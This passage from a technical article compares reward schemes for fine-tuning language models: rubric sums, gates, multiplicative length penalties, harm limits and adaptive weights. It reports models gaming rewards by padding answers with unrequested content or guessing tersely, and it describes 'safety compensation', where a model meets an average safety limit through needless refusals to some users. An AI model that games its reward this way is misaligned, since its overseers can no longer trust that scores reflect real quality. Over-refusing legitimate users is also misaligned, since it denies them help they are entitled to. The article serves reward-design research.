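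The same kind of score did less harm when it was used only to select examples for a model to imitate. RubricHub includes a set of published answers, each with the best rubric score out of six attempts. Fine-tuning on these improved Qwen3-4B on both appropriateness, to 66.3, and coverage, to about 35. The model was copying finished answers, so it had no chance to find easy points of its own. Performance was weaker elsewhere, including a 12-point drop for the larger model on a science test.

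### Where the added material helped

The researchers repeated the experiment in science, general dialogue and writing, using a more general test of appropriateness for all four subjects. They also asked two judges, without any rubric, whether they preferred the answers from before or after training. The percentages leave out ties and inconsistent verdicts:

| | Change in appropriateness | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model |
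|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 66% | 94% |
| Science | −11.2 | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | +16.0 | 0% | 1% |

In writing, the trained model was better by every measure. Empty mentions of an item raised the reward by only 1.3 points, which may be noise. That doesn't seem enough to explain the result, because they gained nothing in science and appropriateness still fell there. Adding relevant material that the user hadn't asked for raised the reward by 11 to 23 points in all four subjects. Extra material may be more useful in a story than in a reply to a worried parent, though the researchers leave the question open.

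The two judges disagreed almost completely about the science answers. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave more credit for completeness than GPT-5.6-luna did. Whether training improved these answers therefore depends on how much extra length is acceptable for a more complete answer.

The science rubrics came from Gunjal and colleagues and already ranked their criteria by importance. They averaged 7.5 criteria, compared with roughly 30 in the other subjects. Either difference, or the subject itself, might explain why science lost less than medicine.

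### Missing criteria or additive scoring

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the damage to faults that the rubrics don't mention. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it mainly to adding up the criteria. The best evidence for the second view is the grouping experiment, because the wording of the criteria did not change.

The single rating is weaker evidence than its score suggests. When the researchers added a needless test to an answer, its reward under the single rating fell by 4.5 points, although no criterion forbade such tests. The judge was apparently supplying missing criteria by applying standards that weren't on the list. With the grouped criteria, the same edit lowered the reward by only 1.4 points.

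Another experiment in the same paper supports Mahmoud and colleagues. The researchers kept the weighted sum but added one criterion to every medical rubric. This criterion required the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the user. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as with grouping. The new criterion also had a large weight, equal to the original rubric's total weight divided by the number of ProRubric groups. For the car accident rubric, this was 58 points, eight times the average criterion's weight. A heavy weight may therefore help if the rubric contains a criterion for the fault in question.

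This criterion resembles the physicians' criteria that measure appropriateness, so some of the gain may come from training on something close to the test. The training judge also applied it badly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the judge's verdicts that the original model's answers failed this criterion, and rated about half of them unwarranted.

Ryu and colleagues had mixed results with a similar idea. They added one criterion requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and another requiring every claim to be correct. The win rate rose only from 3.1% to 4.3% on RubricHub, but from 7.1% to 18.5% on HealthBench. A likely weakness is that each criterion is scored only as yes or no. An answer with one needless sentence fails the first criterion just as an answer with fifty does, so once an answer fails, more padding doesn't lower its score on that criterion.

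Their main method, FORK, avoids this by checking each sentence. *Precision* is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, and the basic version of the reward is the harmonic mean of precision and coverage:

reward = 2 × precision × coverage ÷ (precision + coverage)

This reward is low if either part is low. After training on it, the model's answers averaged 3,533 characters and beat the original model's answers 68% of the time on RubricHub.

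Ryu and colleagues also tried a plain average of precision and coverage, an additive score. Precision was slightly higher than with the harmonic mean (55.3% vs. 53.2%), but coverage was lower (26.2% vs. 32.5%). The model compensated for missing content with cleaner sentences. With the standard reward, which ignored precision, only 25.5% of sentences were necessary and correct. So additive scores don't always lead to padding, but they did when the sum gave credit for extra content and deducted almost nothing for useless or false sentences.

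The two explanations are compatible, and combining the remedies works better than using either alone. ProRubric with the extra criterion reached 43.1 for appropriateness, recovering 61% of the loss. ProRubric alone recovered 38%, and the extra criterion alone recovered 29%. In science, neither scoring the original criteria jointly nor rewriting them one by one recovered more than 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost. ProRubric, which does both, recovered 7.5.

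## Gates, constraints and changing weights

ProRubric still adds up the scores for its groups of criteria, but other methods depart further from a fixed sum. Some withhold all credit until an answer meets the most important requirement, and some multiply scores instead of adding them. Others set a limit on harm or let the weights change during training.

### Gates

A *gate* is a rule that withholds credit until an answer meets a critical requirement. Li and colleagues, who showed how a bonus for brevity can ruin a model's mathematics, used this one:

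reward = correct × (1 + λ × short) ÷ (1 + λ)

"Correct" and "short" are each 1 or 0, and λ sets the size of the bonus. With λ set to 1, a wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and a short correct answer earns 1. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with this gate solved 58% of problems, compared with 63% after training for correctness alone, but its answers were 44% shorter. In a programming test with a bonus for fast code, the gated model solved about 60% of the problems. A model trained on the plain sum solved 35%, down from 46% before training.

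The effect of a gate depends on which requirement controls it. When an answer had to be both correct and short to earn any reward, the same model solved only 22% of the mathematics problems, no better than with the sum, and its answers averaged nine tokens (words or pieces of words). The model probably learned to guess, because a bare guess is always short and occasionally right, while a long correct solution earned nothing.

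Li and colleagues choose the controlling requirement automatically. They train the model briefly on each reward alone and pick the reward that changes its outputs least, on the theory that large changes come from shortcuts. This method picked correctness in all their tests, but they warn that a reward that changes the model little may still differ from what people want.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a gate to rubrics for questions about images. Each criterion is either essential or additional and has a weight from 1 to 3. The reward is the weighted sum, but it drops to zero if the answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Across 15 benchmarks, the trained models averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points more than models rewarded only for a correct final answer. The method also changed how software checked and rescaled each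 criterion, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the gate contributed.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FACES*, trained a model to comfort people in conversations that include images:

reward = (visual + emotion + situation) ÷ 3 × strategy × outcome

The first three scores rate how well the model understands the person, and the other two rate its support strategy and its final reply. All five run from 0 to 1, and a zero for the reply cancels any credit for recognising that the person is sad.

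The researchers ranked 1,829 stored answers by this formula and by a plain average, then compared the top quarter under each. They defined a critical failure as an answer in the bottom quarter for strategy or outcome. Critical failures made up 2.4% of the top answers under the average (11 of 457) and none under the gate. The gate's result is almost true by definition, because the gate multiplies the same two scores that define a failure.

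GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so the ranking within each prompt is more relevant to training. A critical failure ranked first for 14.9% of prompts under the average and 11.1% under the gate. For some prompts, all the stored answers may have been failures. Training without the gate gave slightly worse results on five of six automatic measures, which suggests that the gate has a real but modest benefit.

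### When every answer fails

A gate can leave a model with nothing to learn from. If every answer to a prompt fails the gate, they all score zero and training reinforces none of them. If each answer has a 5% chance of passing, every answer fails on 66% of prompts when the model gives eight answers per prompt, and on 90% when it gives two.

Adding essential criteria makes this worse. If a rubric has four essential criteria and the model has an independent 50% chance of meeting each, only 6% of answers pass, and about 60% of the groups of eight contain no pass. An answer that meets three of the four criteria earns no more than one that meets none.

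In *FACES*, the stored answers had a mean reward of 0.43 under the plain average and 0.035 under the gate. Ren and colleagues therefore train at first only on format and the quality of the reply. Later, they rank the answers to each prompt separately on each of the five scores, and use the gated reward only to shrink the encouragement for answers with a low total. This preserves a training signal but weakens the gate, because an answer with a useless reply still gets a tenth of the usual encouragement for reading the person's emotions well.

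Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, found that a model trained with a gate on each reasoning step was no more accurate than one trained with ordinary GRPO. They gave each step seven scores, including one for logic and one for factual support. If both of these were at least 0.5, the step's reward was a weighted average of all seven scores. Otherwise, the reward was the lower of the logic and factual support scores.

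This was a weak test of gates. The step scores contributed at most 1 point to the reward, while a correct final answer contributed 3. The main comparison used one training run per method and two answers per prompt. With two answers, GRPO's rescaling removes nearly all information about how much their rewards differ. The gate could also give a failing step a higher score than a passing one. A step with 0.49 for both logic and factual support failed and scored 0.49, but a step with 0.5 for both and 0 for everything else passed and scored 0.2.

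The same researchers had more success with a gate for choosing between finished answers. A judge model could overrule the most common answer only if its own choice appeared word for word in the source documents and the common answer did not. With this rule, which also allowed checked repairs, the system got 52 of 300 questions right, compared with 47 when the judge chose freely. The difference is small, but a gate used this way can't leave training with too little signal, because the answers already exist.

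A broader comparison also favours fixed weights over gates. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, trained three models on rubrics with several scoring rules. These are the average scores on six benchmarks, and the last two rows use changing weights, described below:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.8 | 50.0 | 54.4 |
| Veto | 40.2 | 53.7 | 61.4 |
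| Emphasis on the lowest criterion score | 40.6 | 54.0 | 61.3 |
| Equal fixed weights | 43.5 | 58.0 | 65.5 |
| Fixed weights chosen by GPT-4o | 43.3 | 58.6 | 66.4 |
| Focal Reward, starting from equal weights | 45.7 | 60.0 | 67.9 |
| Focal Reward, starting from GPT-4o's weights | 45.3 | 60.0 | 68.9 |

The veto scored three to five points lower than the better set of fixed weights, while the two sets of fixed weights differed by less than one point. How the criteria were combined therefore mattered more here than the weights. But these benchmarks mostly measure overall quality, and a developer would normally add a veto to prevent rare, grave errors, so might accept a lower average score in exchange for fewer of them.

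### Multiplying instead of adding

Multiplication can act as a gradual gate. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, use it to discourage long answers:

reward = task reward ÷ (1 + α × length ÷ average length)

The average is over the answers to the same prompt. At their chosen α of 0.33, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its task reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. If the task reward is zero, shortening the answer does not raise the reward. With a subtracted penalty, shortening such an answer does raise it, and the task reward fell at every penalty strength they tested.

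Ordinary training for chat doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on one benchmark, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343, and raised its score from 77 to 91. With the multiplied reward, the model scored 93 and its answers averaged 1,178 tokens. A reasoning model solved 60% of the problems from a mathematics competition instead of 57%, and used 28% fewer tokens. On one coding test, the multiplied reward did slightly worse than ordinary training, scoring 41.6 against 42.4.

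Despite the paper's title, the formula contains a trade-off. An answer of average length with 80% of the full task reward scores about the same as a perfect answer twice as long. A shorter answer can make up for a lower task reward unless that reward is zero. FORK's harmonic mean of precision and coverage works similarly.

α sets the strength of the trade-off. Setting it to 1 made answers much shorter but brought little improvement over the original model. The researchers looked for the largest value at which a top-scoring answer of average length almost always stayed above its group's average reward. This rule is sensible for stable training, but it doesn't measure how much extra length bothers a reader.

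Multiplication also fails with negative scores. If two translations both score −10, multiplying one by 0.75 gives −7.5 and multiplying the other by 0.6 gives −6, so the longer translation, which has the lower multiplier, scores better. A developer would have to turn the penalties into positive scores, for instance by subtracting them from 100. The starting number then affects the result, because comparisons between products depend on the ratio of the scores. Penalties of 10 and 20 become scores of 90 and 80 if the starting number is 100, but 15 and 5 if it is 25.

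### Limits instead of weights

In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Josef Dai and colleagues at Peking University replaced the fixed penalty for harm with a limit. They trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, using separate human judgments. The policy then had to be as helpful as possible while keeping average harm within the limit. The algorithm does this by maximizing:

helpfulness − λ × (harm − limit)

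Here λ is a *multiplier* that rises during training while average harm is above the limit and falls while average harm is below it.

After three rounds, the share of harmful answers to the evaluation prompts had fallen from 53% to 2.5%. Each round also added new data, so the multiplier alone doesn't explain the drop. Dai and colleagues compared the multiplier directly with fixed penalties for harm. Very low and very high penalties improved one goal at the expense of the other, and a moderate penalty did worse than the adjustable multiplier.

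The multiplier λ still sets how many minor errors count as much as one critical error. In the earlier example of a long manual, the literal style (40 minor errors) and the free style (two critical errors) tie when a critical error counts as much as 20 minor ones. Suppose the client allows an average of one critical error per manual. When λ is below 20, the free style scores better and breaks the limit, so λ rises. When λ is above 20, the literal style scores better and λ falls. The client chose only the limit, but λ settles around 20 and the model uses each style about half the time.

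Any other limit between zero and two critical errors would also give a multiplier of 20 and would change only how often the model used each style. But if a better model could write literal manuals with ten minor errors instead of 40, the multiplier would fall to 5, even though a critical error would do the same harm as before. The multiplier depends on the model's abilities because it measures how many minor errors the model must accept to avoid a critical one.

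The developer must also decide how to measure harm. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a dataset from the same university, labels 265,000 answers by category of harm and as minor, moderate or severe. The data file records these levels as 1, 2 and 3, with 0 for a safe answer. If a developer set a limit on the average of these numbers, three minor harms would count as much as one severe harm. Setting a separate limit for each level would avoid this.

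When a safety limit applies to the average across prompts, a model can meet it by being needlessly cautious with some users while still giving harmful answers to others. Xiyue Peng and colleagues called this "safety compensation" in a 2024 paper on rectified policy optimization. They propose applying the limit to every prompt instead.

Constraints can also fail to protect the main task. Li and colleagues tested an adjustable multiplier in their brevity experiment, and the model did no better than with the plain sum. Results like this depend on which quantity is limited and how strict the limit is, so one failure doesn't count against constraints in general.

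A rule that requires a total to fall can still allow individual harms to get worse. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SiLR*, study language-model agents that relieve overloaded lines in a simulated power grid. In one example, an action changes two overloads from 10 and 10 to 19 and 0.1. The total falls from 20 to 19.1, although one overload nearly doubles. Their rule compares each line separately and accepts an action only if it overloads no new line and makes no existing overload noticeably worse. They trained an agent with a reward based on this comparison. With the rule switched off, the trained agent scored 0.844, compared with 0.778 for the untrained agent. None of the agents trained with the other rewards they tested beat the untrained agent.

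Developers can also set a limit on *conditional value at risk*, a measure from finance that averages the loss over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. Suppose one system loses 2 points on each of 100 pages, while another loses nothing on 95 pages and 25 points on each of the other five. The second has the lower average loss, 1.25 points compared with 2. But its average over the worst 5% of pages is 25, compared with 2 for the first, so it would fail a limit of 10.

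Sapana Chaudhary and colleagues applied this measure to language models in *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2024) to prevent rare toxic outputs. In training, it has a weakness similar to that of a gate, because most sampled outputs lie outside the worst 5% and contribute little or nothing. The severity weights still matter. If a critical error counted for 5 points instead of 25, the second system would meet the limit of 10.

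### Weights that change during training

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, keep the weighted sum but adjust the weights after each stage of training:

weight = base weight × *e*^τ

A criterion's base weight depends on its severity class: nice-to-have, should-have, must-have or contraindication. Groups of similar criteria share a value of τ, which rises if the model fails them more often than average and falls if it fails them less often. The classes stay in order among comparable criteria, so a nice-to-have that the model often fails can't outweigh a must-have. No weight can rise or fall by more than the smallest ratio between neighbouring classes.

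These rules preserve the order of the classes but let the exchange rate between them vary widely. If each class started with five times the weight of the one below, as in MQM, any weight could rise or fall by up to a factor of five. The exchange rate between neighbouring classes could then range from just above 1 to 125.

On the accuracy part of a difficult set of HealthBench questions, Qwen3-4B scored 13.0 with MetaRubric and 10.6 with ordinary GRPO and a fixed rubric. Freezing both the weights and the wording of the criteria lowered the score by 3.2 points. But Dr. GRPO, the variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, scored 13.3 without changing the rubric. Each figure comes from a single training run.

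Fan and Yoon also trained a new copy of the model on MetaRubric's final rubric, which they kept fixed. It scored 9.0, lower than the model trained with ordinary GRPO on the original rubric. The final weights therefore don't seem to be a better estimate of how serious each fault is. If changing the rubric during training helped, it was probably because the changes responded to the errors the model was making at the time.

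Neither weights nor gates can correct a judge that gives credit for missing content. When Fan and Yoon deleted from an answer everything that met a criterion, GPT-4o-mini still marked the criterion as met 82% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so 70% of the time. With such a judge, many answers would pass a gate they should fail. MetaRubric has the judge score separately whether the answer meets the requirement, whether it contains the required content and whether there is evidence for it, and uses the lowest score.

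Focal Reward changes the weights for every group of answers:

new weight ∝ old weight × (1 − saturation)²

Saturation runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the group's answers already meet the criterion, counting the highest-rated answers most. The method then rescales the new weights so that their total stays the same. Huang and colleagues' method scored 1.4 to 2.5 points higher on average across the three models than the better set of fixed weights.

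Unlike MetaRubric, this formula can reverse the order of severity. Suppose a critical criterion has a weight of 5 and a saturation of 0.9, while a minor one has a weight of 1 and a saturation of 0.4. Their new weights are in the ratio 0.05 to 0.36, so the minor criterion counts about seven times as much as the critical one. That may be a good use of training when nearly every answer already meets the critical criterion. But if one answer in the group fails it, doing well on other criteria can easily outweigh that failure because the critical criterion's weight is so small.

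### The decisions that remain

Each method replaces the choice of a fixed exchange rate with other decisions:

| Method | What someone must decide | Exchange rate between grave and slight faults |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | Which requirements are essential and what counts as failing | No finite rate, because nothing offsets a failure |
| Multiplication | How strong each factor is and where its zero lies | Depends on the other scores |
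| Limit on average harm | How to measure harm and how much to allow | Found during training |
| Limit on the worst cases | The same, plus the share of cases to count | Depends on which cases are worst |
| MetaRubric | Severity classes, base weights and speed of adjustment | Changes between stages, within bounds |
| Focal Reward | Starting weights and strength of adjustment | Changes with every group and can reverse |

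A gate suits a requirement that the model can already meet fairly often and that a judge can check reliably. It does not distinguish between two answers that both fail, even if one contains a slightly wrong dose and the other a lethal one.

People may find limits easier to set than weights. A hospital could probably agree that no more than one leaflet in 10,000 should contain a wrong dose, even if it couldn't say how many clumsy sentences are as bad as one wrong dose. But to be reasonably confident that the true rate was below that limit, the hospital would need to test about 30,000 leaflets, even if it found no wrong doses in them.
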